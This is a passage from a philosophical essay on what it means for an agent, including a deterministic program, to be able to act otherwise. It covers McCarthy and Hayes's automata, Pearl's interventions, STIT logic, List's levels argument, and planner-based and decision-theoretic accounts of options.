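This account assumes that somebody has already divided the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes raise this difficulty themselves by imagining two Martians who observe a meeting. One sees several interacting people, while the other treats all the heads in the room as one automaton and all the bodies as another. They will disagree about abilities, because the second Martian sees a single agent that can make everybody stand up at once, while the first may see nobody who can.

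The first Martian can argue that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. His argument will be especially convincing when the meeting ends, because the heads then stop interacting with one another and each leaves with its body.

McCarthy and Hayes support this with a counting argument. The states of an automaton with *k* states and no inputs can be placed in separate cells of a grid with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *mn* is at least *k*. The automaton is then a system of two parts, one whose state is the row and another whose state is the column. There are (*mn*)!/(*mn* − *k*)! ways to fill the grid, so the automaton has many possible divisions.

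In most of them, the next row depends on the exact column the system is in, and the next column on the exact row. Each part has to send the other its complete state at every step, so separating them gains little. A division is useful if many states of one part have the same effect on the other, so that a few signals are enough. There are far fewer systems of two parts joined by so few signals than there are automata with *k* states, so only a small proportion of automata have a good division. McCarthy and Hayes argue, without working out the numbers, that it would be very unusual for an automaton with one good division to have another that is more than a relabeling of the first. They apply this to the real world and conclude that our ordinary division into people and things almost certainly has a "unique, objective and usually preferred status".

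The argument is good against the view that all divisions are equally natural. It is weaker as a proof of uniqueness, because it treats the world as if it were drawn at random from all possible automata. A system with one good division is unusually regular, and that regularity may produce other good divisions. Suppose two lamps both switch between on and off at every step. The pair has four states, and the obvious division is into the first lamp and the second. But we could also divide it into the first lamp and a part that records whether the lamps match. The first lamp switches at every step and the match never changes, so neither part needs a signal from the other. By the standard of few signals, the two divisions are equally good, but one is not a relabeling of the other, since only the second has a part that never changes.

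What would have happened depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose both lamps are on. If the first were off, the second would still be on with the second lamp held fixed, but not with the match held fixed. In *Useful Counterfactuals*, Costello and McCarthy (1999) call such conditionals "cartesian" because they change one coordinate of a point and keep the others. They accept that the truth of such a conditional depends on the theory that supplies the coordinates.

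Everyone would prefer the division into lamps because we know other things about lamps, for instance that we can unplug one and leave the other. McCarthy and Hayes would probably accept this reply. They write that a model is preferred because it agrees with a large number of facts, so they advise against judging a single counterfactual on its own.

Even if there were only one way to divide the room into people and things, we would still have to choose where to cut inside a person. The first Martian's picture of the room includes the joints, the nerves and the organ of will, and the answer about the unicycle depends on which of these we cut at. For an embedded agent, this choice matters more than how the Martians divide the room, and later researchers have tried to treat where to place such boundaries as a formal question in its own right.

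### Pearl's interventions

An intervention sets a variable or signal directly and leaves the model's other rules unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl based a theory of causation on interventions. In his models, each variable has an equation that represents the mechanism producing its value. To predict the effects of an action, we replace one variable's equation with a chosen value and work out the consequences from the remaining equations.

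This is very nearly what McCarthy and Hayes do when they cut a line. They use the cut for counterfactuals as well as for "can". To evaluate "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", we take the state of the world yesterday, cut the nerves where they leave the speaker's head, and send the signals for striking a match. Whether the match lights is then a well-defined question, and the answer depends on things like whether the match was wet. McCarthy and Hayes thought a program could learn from its mistakes by using such counterfactuals to find out what it should have done.

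There are two differences. An intervention sets one particular value, whereas "can" requires that some sequence of values would bring about the result. And McCarthy and Hayes assume that the state *s* is given, while Pearl includes a step for inferring it. He explained that step in June 2000, in a published exchange about Costello and McCarthy's *Useful Counterfactuals*, with the example of a firing squad. A captain gives an order, the riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. To work out whether he would have died if the first rifleman had not shot, we first infer from the death that the captain gave the order. We then remove the mechanism that makes the first rifleman obey. The prisoner still dies, because another rifleman obeys the order.

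Pearl's main complaint in the exchange was that "change one thing and keep the rest" is empty until we know what "the rest" consists of. His own answer is to keep the mechanisms fixed, rather than the facts or the variables. He warned that this requires us to mark certain statements as mechanisms, match each mechanism with one variable, and decide which mechanisms a given "if" clause disturbs. Costello and McCarthy had a theorem that connected their coordinates with Pearl's equations, but they conceded that it did not address where the coordinates or the equations came from. Another participant, Graham White, pointed out that physicists change coordinates all the time, to make a problem easier to solve or to bring out some feature of it, and asked whether Costello and McCarthy's theory allowed this. They answered that it allowed changes of vocabulary for convenience, but that they had not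 looked into when two descriptions describe the same state.

So Pearl gives a precise account of what the cut does, but the second Martian could write down equations too. Embedded agents also raise a particular difficulty. Pearl treats an action as something that enters the model from outside, and he accepts that a model of the entire universe would have no interventions, because nothing would be left outside to make them. When we cut the toy program's output line, nobody outside supplies the new output. We are only calculating with a system that differs from the real one at a single point. Keeping everything else fixed may also be wrong if the room contains a second copy of the program, or a device that has already predicted its output, since the copy and the prediction would not change.

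### McCarthy's second thoughts

McCarthy and Hayes did not propose modeling a real room with automata. They estimated that representing one person's knowledge might take 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ states. The connections between automata are fixed, so a person who might pick up any object in the room would need a connection to each one. Nobody knows another person well enough to list their internal states.

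McCarthy's *Notes on Automata and Artificial Intelligence* (1975) separates two uses of the model. The first is to define concepts such as ability and causality and study their properties in small systems. The second is to represent actual systems, which would require better ways to describe automata, since even a pocket calculator has too many states to list in a table. McCarthy also mentions automata for which we specify only a set of possible next states. His example is an airline customer who may reserve a seat or cancel a reservation at any time, where we do not want to specify which.

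A companion note, *Concepts Defined Relative to a Theory* (1980), explains how such an indeterminate automaton can arise. We start with an automaton that has an enormous number of states and keep track of only a few functions of its state. The values of these functions are the states of a new, coarser automaton, in which one state may have many possible successors. The note concludes that we can define counterfactual concepts only in terms of a theory of the world, not the world itself, but that they can still be quite useful. This position is less confident than that of 1969, when the division into people and things was taken to be objective.

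In *Free will and determinism*, a letter to the computer scientist Don Perlis, McCarthy (1984) still held that replacing a robot's outputs with external inputs was the right way to describe what it can do. But he admitted that his paper with Hayes had "left itself open to carping" because it had not made clear enough that the various uses of "can" require many different systems of automata. He also thought that philosophers concentrate on "could have" because they are interested in praise and blame. A robot has more use for "can", since it has to list what it could achieve next and only occasionally has to review its mistakes.

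### Possibility and conditional together

McCarthy and Hayes's definition has a modal part and a counterfactual part, much like the act conditional analysis. The modal part, "there is a sequence of signals", is a claim of possibility. The counterfactual part, "this sequence would take the system to a state that satisfies π", is a conditional, and in a closed system the equations determine whether it is true.

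The possible courses of events are runs of the altered system *S*ₚ. The original system *S* has only one run from a given starting state, and in the three-automaton example that run begins with automaton 1 sending a 2. As a claim about *S*, "automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1" is counterfactual, because it concerns a signal that automaton 1 will not send. But it is not a counterpossible, because we suppose only that the line carries a 1, not that the rule "send 2 in state 0" yields a 1 in state 0. McCarthy also separated the actual system from the possibilities in his later theory of choice, in which a deterministic mechanism uses a non-deterministic theory to compute what to do.

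The definition avoids the circularity in Mandelkern and colleagues' account of available actions by counting every signal that a line can carry as available. This works only because whoever drew the lines and chose their signals has already decided what the agent's options are.

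## Can a deterministic world contain branches for an agent to choose between?

Cutting an automaton's output lines turns a system with one possible run into a system with many. Logicians who study agency usually start with a system that has many possible runs. They model it as a tree in which a moment can have several continuations. A complete path through the tree is a history, which is one way the world could go from beginning to end. At each moment an agent has a set of choices, and each choice keeps some of the continuations and rules out the others.

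In such a model, an agent can ensure a result if it has at least one choice after which every remaining continuation contains that result. This condition contains no "if" and doesn't mention trying, so it is a purely modal account of ability. To apply it, we only need to know which histories are possible and how the agent's choices divide them.

### Some choice, all outcomes

The philosopher Mark Brown built a logic of ability on this form in 1988. In his models, each possible world comes with a collection of clusters, which are sets of worlds. We can think of a cluster as everything that might happen if the agent acted in a particular way. Then:

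the agent can bring about *p* if and only if there is a cluster in which *p* is true in every world.

Both rules that Kenny rejected fail in this logic, as he thought they should. The cluster for the hopeless darts player's throw contains worlds where the dart misses as well as worlds where it hits, and the cluster for drawing a card contains worlds where the card is red and worlds where it is black.

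Some other rules still hold. If an agent can bring about *p*, and *p* implies *q*, then it can bring about *q*. But an agent that can bring about *p* and can bring about *q* may be unable to bring about both. For example, someone with ten pounds may be able to buy lunch or a book, but not both.

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced STIT logic, named for "sees to it that", at about the same time. It describes what agents do as well as what they can do. At each moment, the model divides the histories through that moment into separate sets, one for each of the agent's choices. On a given history, the agent sees to it that *p* if *p* holds on every history in the same set. The agent *can* see to it that *p* if it does so on some history through that moment. A common version also requires that *p* fail on at least one history through the moment, since otherwise every agent would always see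 to it that two and two make four.

Marc Pauly's coalition logic applies the same form to groups. A group can ensure *p* if its members have a combination of choices that leads to *p* whatever everyone else does. Alternating-time temporal logic, by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, extends this to many steps. Each member of the group has a strategy, which gives an action for every state that may arise, instead of a single choice. Computer scientists use it to check, for example, whether a signal controller can prevent two trains from ever being on the same stretch of track, whatever the drivers do.

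A corridor with one light and two switches can show how these logics work. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. Ann and Ben each set a switch at the same moment, but Ann can take out the bulb instead.

| | Ben: up | Ben: down |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: up | off | on |
| Ann: down | on | off |
| Ann: takes out the bulb | off | off |

Ann can ensure that the corridor is dark, because the bottom row contains only "off". She can't ensure that it is lit, because every row contains an "off". Ben can't ensure either result, because both columns are mixed. Together they can ensure either one, because their two choices pick out a single cell.

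Suppose Ann flips her switch up and Ben leaves his down, so the corridor is lit. In STIT logic, Ann has not seen to it that the corridor is lit, because it would be dark on a history where she makes the same choice and Ben makes the other. Ben has not seen to it either, but they have done so jointly. If both flip their switches up, the corridor is dark, but Ann has not seen to it that it is dark, although she could have by taking out the bulb.

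The order of "some" and "all" matters. Whatever Ben chooses, Ann has a choice that lights the corridor, but no single choice of hers lights it for all of Ben's choices. McCarthy and Hayes's canₐ has the same order, with signals from outside the system in Ben's place. Cartesian frames, a formalism for comparing different agent boundaries, use this kind of table with the whole environment in Ben's place.

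The form is too strict to capture the everyday "can". A skilled golfer can make an easy shot, but however he swings, there is some continuation in which a gust carries the ball away. To call him able, the modeler has to leave the gust out of the tree or replace "all outcomes" with "a large enough share of them". Either way, the ability statement depends partly on the modeler's decision.

### Opening a safe

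Now suppose Ben sets his switch first and Ann sets hers afterwards. Ann has a strategy that always lights the corridor, which is to set her switch opposite to Ben's. In its original form, alternating-time logic therefore implies that she can ensure light. But if she can't see Ben's switch, and the power stays off until both have finished, she can't follow this strategy, because it requires her to act differently in two situations that look the same to her.

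A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all states the agent can't tell apart. Ann has no uniform strategy that lights the corridor in both cases. A policy that depends only on what the agent has observed is automatically uniform. All of a program's policies are of this kind, because a program can act only on its inputs and memory.

The standard example is a safe. It has a three-digit code, which happens to be 417, and an alarm goes off after one wrong attempt. A burglar who has never seen the code has a strategy that would open the safe, which is to dial 417. This strategy is even uniform, since it prescribes the same digits whatever the code is. So requiring uniformity is not enough to make it false that she can open the safe. We also need to say something about what she knows:

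- There is a strategy that opens the safe in its actual state.
- In every state that the burglar can't rule out, there is some strategy that opens the safe.
- There is one strategy that opens the safe in every state that the burglar can't rule out.

The first two statements are true of the burglar. She even knows that some strategy would work, because she knows that the safe has a code. The third statement, which comes closest to what we mean by knowing how to open a safe, is false of her. If *w* ranges over the states she can't rule out and σ over uniform strategies, the second statement has the form "for all *w* there is a σ" and the third has the form "there is a σ for all *w*". The order of the quantifiers is reversed, as in the corridor light example, with the burglar's ignorance in place of Ben.

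The man who can't dial the President's number has the same problem. Logics of knowledge represent both cases by directly specifying which states an agent can't tell apart.

The burglar can know how to open the safe without knowing the code at the start. If the owner keeps the code on a slip of paper in a drawer and the burglar knows this, then "read the slip and dial the code" works in all one thousand states. The strategy is uniform even though she dials different digits in different states, because she can tell the states apart once she has read the slip.

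The toy program meets the knowledge condition about as well as any agent could. It has both payoffs as inputs, and "take 5" gets the five whatever the payoffs are. But there is no history in which it returns "take 5" at this table, and that, rather than ignorance, stops it from taking the five.

### Only one history

Belnap and his colleagues meant their branches literally, and subtitled their main book on STIT *Agents and Choices in Our Indeterminist World*. In a deterministic world, only one history passes through each moment, so an agent's only choice is the set containing that history. "The agent has a choice after which *p* happens on every history" then means only "*p* will happen". By this definition, the toy program can take the ten but not the five, because it will take the ten.

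Engineers who use alternating-time logic can ignore this problem because their tree describes what the track and signals permit before anyone has written the controller. Once they install a deterministic controller, the branches at its decision points disappear. Like McCarthy and Hayes's definition, the tree describes the options open to any controller in that position.

The philosopher Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, tries to find branches for a particular agent in a world that has none at the physical level. The conditional analysis would avoid this difficulty, but he thinks it is too weak. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, considers an improved version by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, which uses two conditionals: the agent would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to, and would have chosen to if he had wanted to badly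 enough. The second is meant to deal with addicts and people like Larry, who can't bring themselves to choose. List replies that both conditionals may be true of someone for whom acting otherwise was strictly impossible, and that we could hardly blame such a person.

### Two physical states and one breakfast

List's model has two levels. The lower level, which we assume is deterministic, consists of complete physical states of the world. A physical history assigns one such state to each time.

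The higher level consists of states of the agent and its everyday surroundings, as described by our best theory of human action. The physical state determines the agent-level state, but many physical states can give rise to the same one. If we translate a physical history into agent-level terms moment by moment, we get an agent-level history. Something is possible for the agent at a given time if it happens in at least one agent-level history that matches the actual one up to that time.

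Suppose Martha is in her kitchen at 8:00, deciding between tea and coffee. Two physical states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, fit this description and differ only in exactly when a few nerve cells fire. The laws take *s*₁ to *t*₁, in which she makes tea, and *s*₂ to *t*₂, in which she makes coffee.

| | 8:00 | 8:01 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical history 1 | *s*₁ | *t*₁ |
| Physical history 2 | *s*₂ | *t*₂ |
| Agent-level history 1 | considers tea and coffee | makes tea |
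| Agent-level history 2 | considers tea and coffee | makes coffee |

The physical histories never branch, because they have no state in common. The agent-level histories are the same at 8:00 and different at 8:01, so they do branch. Even if the world is actually in *s*₁, it is possible at 8:00 for Martha to make coffee.

The model shows that determinism at one level is consistent with branching at another. List needs a further argument to show that the higher level is the right one for "can". He holds that our best guide to what exists in any domain is its best scientific theory. We believe in electrons because they are indispensable to physics. Decision theory and game theory rely on agents having more than one option, and adding or removing an option that nobody takes can change their predictions of what people will do. List concludes that we should take those options as seriously as we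 take electrons.

He also thinks we ordinarily speak this way. "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" normally means that he could have done so in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the entire physical history of the world up to the stabbing. This is Kratzer's semantics with a particular choice of what to hold fixed.

Since List's definition requires only one suitable history, a lucky bullseye counts as something the player could do. He acknowledges this in a footnote and mentions David Storrs-Fox's suggestion to also require that the agent would succeed if she tried. That would bring back a conditional. Another remedy would be to group the agent-level histories into choices and require the result to occur in every history of at least one choice, as Brown does.

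### Is the branch only a missing detail?

If Martha is in *s*₁, it is hard to see what *s*₂ has to do with her. Coffee follows from *s*₂, but the world was never in that state. The two histories look like a single fork only because the higher-level description omits the detail that distinguishes them. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) presses this objection with a video game. The game on the screen seems able to go either of two ways, but each way requires a different state of the underlying code, and the code is already in one of them. A player who learned this would be right to conclude that the game could only ever have gone one way, and that the screen did not show enough to predict which.

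On this view, List's proposal doesn't avoid the old argument from determinism. For Martha to make coffee, either the physical past would have had to be different or the laws would have had to fail. Many philosophers have defended the ability to do otherwise by accepting one of these consequences, which they admit sounds odd. List's proposal was attractive because it seemed to require neither.

List answers that the old argument mixes levels by putting statements about particles inside claims about what people have a choice about. *No Easy Compatibilism* finds nothing wrong with such mixtures. We can sensibly ask whether anyone has a choice about there being beer in the fridge, or about there being an electron in a particle collider. Someone may well have a choice about the electron if pressing a button put it there.

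In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List says the most common objection to his view is that the branching is merely a matter of ignorance. One of his replies is that the objection only repeats what he has already granted. The physical state does settle what happens next, but indeterminism at the agent's level means that the *agent-level* state doesn't, and that is still true. He also cites a result he proved with Marcus Pivato, that there could consistently be a series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, with no lowest level. In such a world it would make no sense to ask whether things were "really" deterministic. He adds that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from the smaller set she considers, so they can't think of options as mere products of her imagination.

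The reply about definitions is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The critics accept that Martha's agent-level state leaves her choice of drink open, but deny that this is enough for her to be able to make coffee. The endless series of levels shows that there need not be a privileged level, but we have no reason to think that our world has such a series, and a computer certainly has a level at which its next step is settled.

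Wright (2022) argues in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* that physical information is relevant to higher-level possibility. He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom passes through, and a green light if it hits the surround. Every firing looks the same to an observer, so by List's definition either light could come on. Now suppose a detector measures the atom's path just after its release, and long experience has shown that atoms on that path always go through the slit. Wright thinks we would no longer say that the green light could come on this time. He sees no difference in principle between the machine and a person in London who says on Friday that she could go to Manchester on Saturday, when the atoms of her body are already determined to stay in London.

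List can answer that the machine isn't an agent. He distinguishes two kinds of indeterminism, randomness and having options, and says that theories of human action describe the second. Martha and the machine do differ, but the two-level model doesn't explain the difference, because her fork and the machine's arise in exactly the same way. A higher-level description that omits some detail can make room for options, but we can't tell from it which forks are options and which are only gaps in the description.

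Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, puts the objection in terms of probabilities. In his example, the physical level has three possible starting states, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each leads to its own successors with certainty. The second and third states share an agent-level description for two steps and differ at the third step. Given that shared description, one outcome has probability 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the other has probability 0.625. The agent-level history seems to branch only because the probability was spread over several starting states. If the world starts in the third state and we give that state probability 1, its outcome also has probability 1. Gebharter argues that spreading the probability makes sense for asking whether an agent can *feel* free in a deterministic world, but List set out to show that an agent can *be* free.

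All three criticisms assume that nothing is possible for an agent unless it is possible given the actual physical state. List rejects this assumption, and his opponents have given no reason to accept it that doesn't depend on their intuitions about "can". Since speakers hold different facts fixed when they use "can" on different occasions, each side may be describing a real use of the word. This point doesn't require the two levels, though. List's main addition is the principle that we should hold fixed whatever our best theory of the agent mentions.

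### A program with nothing left out

List accepts that his defense would fail if psychology itself turned out to be deterministic. He doesn't expect this, because research on people's genes and upbringing usually explains only part of the variation in what they do. But we already have the complete theory of the toy program. Its agent-level state consists of the two payoffs and the rule for comparing them, which together determine that it takes the ten.

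The toy program has many physical states for each agent-level state. It may be stored in different parts of the computer's memory, and the exact voltages vary from run to run. But all of these physical states lead to "take 10". Engineers design digital circuits so that small differences in voltage don't affect the next step. The agent would have branches to choose between only if some physical states that share an agent-level state led to different actions, and a computer that works properly is built to prevent this.

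We could make a branch by describing the program more coarsely, such as "a program choosing between two notes". In some physical states that fit this description, the program takes the five, but those states contain different code or payoffs. List's own principle rules out this description, since any theory of the program's choices would include the payoffs.

A chess program that breaks ties with a seeded random-number generator comes closer to what List needs. If two moves have equal scores, the seed determines which one the program plays, and an account of the program's reasons would leave out the seed. The program's agent-level history can therefore branch to either move. But it can't branch to a move with a lower score, which is the kind of move McCarthy's "I can, but I won't" was about. For people, List can say that our theories allow for weakness of will, so that even someone's beliefs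 and preferences together don't settle what she does, but he can't say this about the chess program, which is never weak-willed.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks it would be an over-interpretation to credit a simple chess computer with free will. We can treat each position on the board as a state and the program as a fixed rule that takes each state to the next, and this describes the computer's behavior just as well as talk of goals and choices does. He allows in a footnote that the rule may be impossible to state without the function that scores the moves, in which case we would still be talking about choice. A more complex system would qualify as having free will if we could not explain what it does without treating it as an agent that chooses between options, even if its algorithms were deterministic.

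This test makes a program's options depend on how hard the program is to explain in other ways. McCarthy's Martians, who predict a chess program's moves from its electronics, might never need to describe it as choosing. Complexity alone also doesn't produce branches. If a large program's goals, information and method of deciding together determine its output, its agent-level history has no branches, even if nobody could understand the program without mentioning its goals. We might still explain its behavior by listing several options and saying why it took one of them, but those options would be the alternatives that the program compares, not branches in List's sense. "Take 5" and "take 10" are also most naturally described as alternatives that the program compares.

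## Are options just the entries a planning program considers?

If a program's options are the alternatives it compares, we can look for them in its memory instead of in the laws of nature. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) does this with the planner, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of AI program. A planner starts with a description of the present state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

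One search method, forward chaining, keeps a growing collection of states that the planner has found a way to reach. Yudkowsky labels these states "reachable". Suppose a planner for car journeys starts in San Jose. It finds a road to San Francisco and labels San Francisco reachable, then finds a road from there to Berkeley and labels Berkeley reachable too. If the goal gets the label, the planner has a plan. The car hasn't moved during this search, and the final plan may not go through San Francisco.

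Yudkowsky suggests that people have an instinctive planner of this kind, and that "I could get to San Francisco" reports that the planner has labeled that outcome reachable. The planner can't derive the label for the actions themselves, so it counts them as reachable from the start; otherwise it would have nothing to search. It then labels anything else reachable if it would follow from something already labeled reachable. For example, you can break a window because you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break it.

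### Reachable and physically possible

Planners also rule states out. A domino on a checkered board always covers one square of each color, so dominoes can't exactly cover a board with more squares of one color than the other. Similarly, no arrangement of gears can make a perpetual motion machine, because physics rules it out. Yudkowsky thinks the puzzle about free will arises when people hear that the world is deterministic and mark all actions except one as impossible in this way, which seems to conflict with the "reachable" label their own planning gives the other actions.

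He argues that there is no real conflict. Suppose a man with no wish to die is standing at the edge of a cliff. He could jump, because jumping is one of the actions his planning starts from. It may also be physically impossible that he will jump, because his brain is built never to select that action. The toy program could take the five in the same sense.

This account is close to McCarthy and Hayes's definition, which requires only that a suitable sequence of outputs exist. But Yudkowsky describes "could" as what it feels like to have *found* such a sequence. If a chess player has a checkmate in three moves that she hasn't noticed, she can give checkmate by McCarthy and Hayes's definition, but she hasn't yet labeled it reachable in her planning.

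### Greedy John

McCarthy gave the idea of choosing between entries a logical form in his theory of simple deterministic free will. He used the situation calculus, a language in which Result(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that follows if action *a* happens in situation *s*. For an agent with two actions, the theory has two formulas, which we can write slightly more simply as:

```
Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

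Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    a1  if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
    a2  otherwise
```

The first formula means that the agent does whatever it chooses. The second means that it chooses *a*₁ if it prefers the result of *a*₁, and otherwise chooses *a*₂.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. Action *A*₁ would leave John with 2 million dollars, and *A*₂ with 1 million. The formulas imply that John does *A*₁.

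The Result function on its own gives a branching theory, because it specifies an outcome for each action without specifying which action occurs. The rule for Choose makes the whole theory deterministic but doesn't remove any branches. Even after we prove that John does *A*₁, Result(*A*₂, *S*₀) is still a situation in which he has 1 million dollars. There is no contradiction, because the theory never implies that *A*₂ occurs.

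McCarthy adds that the results an agent computes belong to a simplified space of "approximate situations" rather than being complete states of the world. He considers designing this space part of the problem of building human-level AI. The situation after *A*₂ can include John's wealth and leave out how a man so greedy came to do *A*₂. This makes the alternatives easy to represent, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. For simplicity, McCarthy also leaves out the axioms stating that *A*₁ and *A*₂ are exactly the actions available. The theory therefore assumes John's list of options, as the toy program assumes its two labels.

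The two formulas explain why McCarthy credits the searching noughts-and-crosses program with choices, but not the table-driven one. Only the searching program computes a result for each empty square and compares the results. It would play differently if we told it to try to lose, but someone would have to rewrite the table to make the other program do so. An ArtsJournal description compares a table-driven machine to a person who keeps a list of rules in his wallet and follows them without knowing why.

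McCarthy thinks most animal behavior is also like this, and suggests an experiment to check. An ape pushes a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 combinations. If an ape trained on 32 of them got the other 32 right without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that the ape was predicting the consequences of each push.

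McCarthy's criterion is useful for identifying which systems deliberate, but it is a poor test of what they can do. If the table contains a losing move where a winning one was available, we would say that the program could have won, even though it never considered the winning move. McCarthy and Hayes's definition implies the same.

### Choice machines and planets

The computer scientist Gary Drescher uses the term "choice machine" for a machine that selects actions by their consequences. His talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009) gives the example of an agent standing between some fruit and a cliff in a simulated, fully deterministic world. The agent works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left, so it moves right. It never moves left, partly because it worked out what would happen if it did.

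Drescher regards choice as a kind of computation. He thinks that objecting that no choice takes place because the outcome was already determined is like objecting that a computer isn't really adding because the sum was already determined. An agent that refused to compare actions because it believed nothing could change would also get less fruit. He admits that he has no formal theory of the relation "would be the case if", on which the whole process depends.

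Anna Salamon calls this kind of program a "Could/Would/Should" agent, or could-should agent for short. To specify one, we list the actions it "could" take and assign each a payoff it "would" get. The agent then takes the action with the highest payoff.

Critics objected that almost anything fits this description. A planet would follow a different orbit if the bodies around it had different masses, and physicists can describe its actual orbit as the one that minimizes a certain quantity. So perhaps the planet "considers" other orbits and "prefers" the one it follows.

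The best reply is to look for a physical record of the alternatives that helps produce the behavior. The toy program stores the number 5 as the payoff of an action it won't take, and replacing this number with 20 changes the program's output. No part of a planet stores the value of an orbit that the planet doesn't follow. An interpreter might still match the movements of atoms in a rock to the steps of a chess program, but the interpretation would have to contain the chess program's calculations, so the rock would contribute nothing. This test separates chess programs from planets, though it leaves some borderline cases, such as partly precomputed tables.

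Salamon's definition also lets us build a could-should agent around any made-up list, and this consequence matters more for ability. If we add "fly to the Moon" to the toy program's list with a payoff of a million, the program will still compare its entries and select the best one, but it won't go to the Moon.

### Why the program must not know its choice yet

A program that compares actions must reason from assumptions such as "suppose my output is 'take 5'" and "suppose my output is 'take 10'". One of these is false, but Yudkowsky points out that the program can't determine which until it has finished. If its premises already included "my output is 'take 10'", assuming that it takes the five would contradict them, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that reasons with probabilities would get 0/0, as Emmy did. Until the program determines its output, it can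 make each assumption in turn without contradicting anything it has worked out so far.

The program can't replace the comparison with a prediction of what it will choose. If it did whatever it predicted, a prediction that it would take the five would be just as accurate as a prediction that it would take the ten, so accuracy would be no basis for choosing the larger note.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* tries to prove that such ignorance is unavoidable. Suppose some subroutine could always compute a program's choice in advance. We could then write a program that runs the subroutine on itself and does something other than what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. A note on the post says its author does not currently endorse it. The argument shows that no subroutine can predict every program that calls it, but a particular program may call a subroutine and do what it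 predicts. The toy program's output is also easy to work out from its code. Designers of agents that reason by proof therefore have to take special care that an agent doesn't discover its choice too early.

Ignorance makes the alternatives usable without making them options. Yudkowsky contrasts "I could have a heart attack at any time" with "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". Someone's ignorance may make the first true, but the second is still false. An ability statement also doesn't become false when the ignorance ends. After the toy program has returned "take 10", its output is known, but its programmer can still say that it could have taken the five.

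### Broken arms and missing entries

If options were just the entries a planning program considers, a robot could never be wrong about its options, which is hard to believe. Suppose a robot's planner lists "raise the left arm", but the motor in that arm has burned out, and an engineer has fitted a new gripper but forgotten to add it to the list. The robot would then have the option of raising its broken arm but not the option of using its working gripper.

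Decision theorists face the same problem. They usually rank actions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is given the action. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that this calculation works for any proposition. "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" has a very high expected utility, but it makes no sense to tell anyone to bring it about now. The theory therefore needs a separate account of what an agent's options are.

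Hedden is interested in what an agent ought to do given her beliefs. If your friend has a headache and you have good reason to think your pills are painkillers, you ought in this sense to offer them, even if they are actually rat poison.

Hedden gives a counterexample to the obvious proposal that options are whatever the agent can in fact do. In the example, which Schwarz quotes in *What are our options? (again)*, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and this would be better than turning back or looking for an easier crossing. But she seriously doubts that she can, so Hedden thinks fording the creek isn't what she ought to do.

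Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows how such cases distort the calculation. Suppose you find a blueberry bush but think its berries may be poisonous tutsan berries. You can eat a blueberry, but the probability of being poisoned given that you eat a blueberry is about zero, so if "eat a blueberry" is on your list, the calculation leaves out the danger. "Raise my arms" causes similar trouble if you aren't quite sure that your arms work. It scores well just because it implies that you aren't paralyzed, which is no reason to raise them.

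If options are instead whatever the agent *believes* she can do, the theory may recommend an act she can't perform. Schwarz imagines an agent who believes that her options are *A* and *B* when they are really *A* and *C*. If *B* has a higher expected utility than *A*, the theory recommends *B*, even though she can't do it.

Hedden concludes that an agent must be able to do whatever counts as an option for her, that she must believe she can do it, and that which options she has must depend only on her beliefs and desires. He also rejects the proposal that options are what the agent *knows* she can do. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may know different things, because only true beliefs count as knowledge. He holds that an agent's options are all and only the decisions she can make now. Jane's option is to *decide* to ford the creek, and the expected utility of this decision reflects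 the chance that she won't get across.

Koon (2019) argues in *Options must be external* that even decisions can't meet Hedden's requirements. For any decision you can make, there could be someone with exactly your beliefs and desires whom a hidden demon would stop from making it. That person can't make the decision, so it isn't one of her options. But if options depend only on beliefs and desires, it isn't one of yours either. The same reasoning applies to every other decision, so nobody ever has any options. Koon keeps the requirement that an agent can take her options and drops the idea that her beliefs and desires alone determine them. This seems right, and it applies equally to planners, since a fault between the planner and the motors can remove an ability without changing any entry the planner considers.

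### Labels without descriptions

Schwarz also thinks that decisions, as we ordinarily describe them, are too coarse to be options. An experienced marksman adjusts his joints to the wind and the quality of his rifle, selecting one of thousands of slightly different postures. The ordinary description of his decision, "I'll shoot at the target", fits all of them. A description of the exact forces in his joints would fit only one, but he wouldn't recognize it as what he had chosen.

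His solution comes from robotics. Each internal state that can control the agent's behavior gets its own tag, such as *X**, that doesn't describe anything. The agent chooses between tags and learns from experience what tends to follow each one. For example, a robot might assign probability 0.8 to moving left if it chooses *X** and 0.2 to staying where it is. If it learns that the floor is slippery, it may change both probabilities to 0.5, but *X** remains on its list.

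This explains the broken arm rather well. The robot can still send the command that used to raise the arm, so the tag for that command belongs on the list. The robot is wrong about what the command will do, and it can correct this after a few attempts. Koon's demon is harder to deal with, because it prevents the command itself. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only to agents who have full control over their decisions.

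Two of his conditions describe a good list. The first is that every option on it must be something the agent can make true, which the robot's list violates if it includes a command the robot cannot send. The second is that for everything the agent can make true, the list must include an option that would bring it about, which the robot's list violates if the engineer forgets the gripper.

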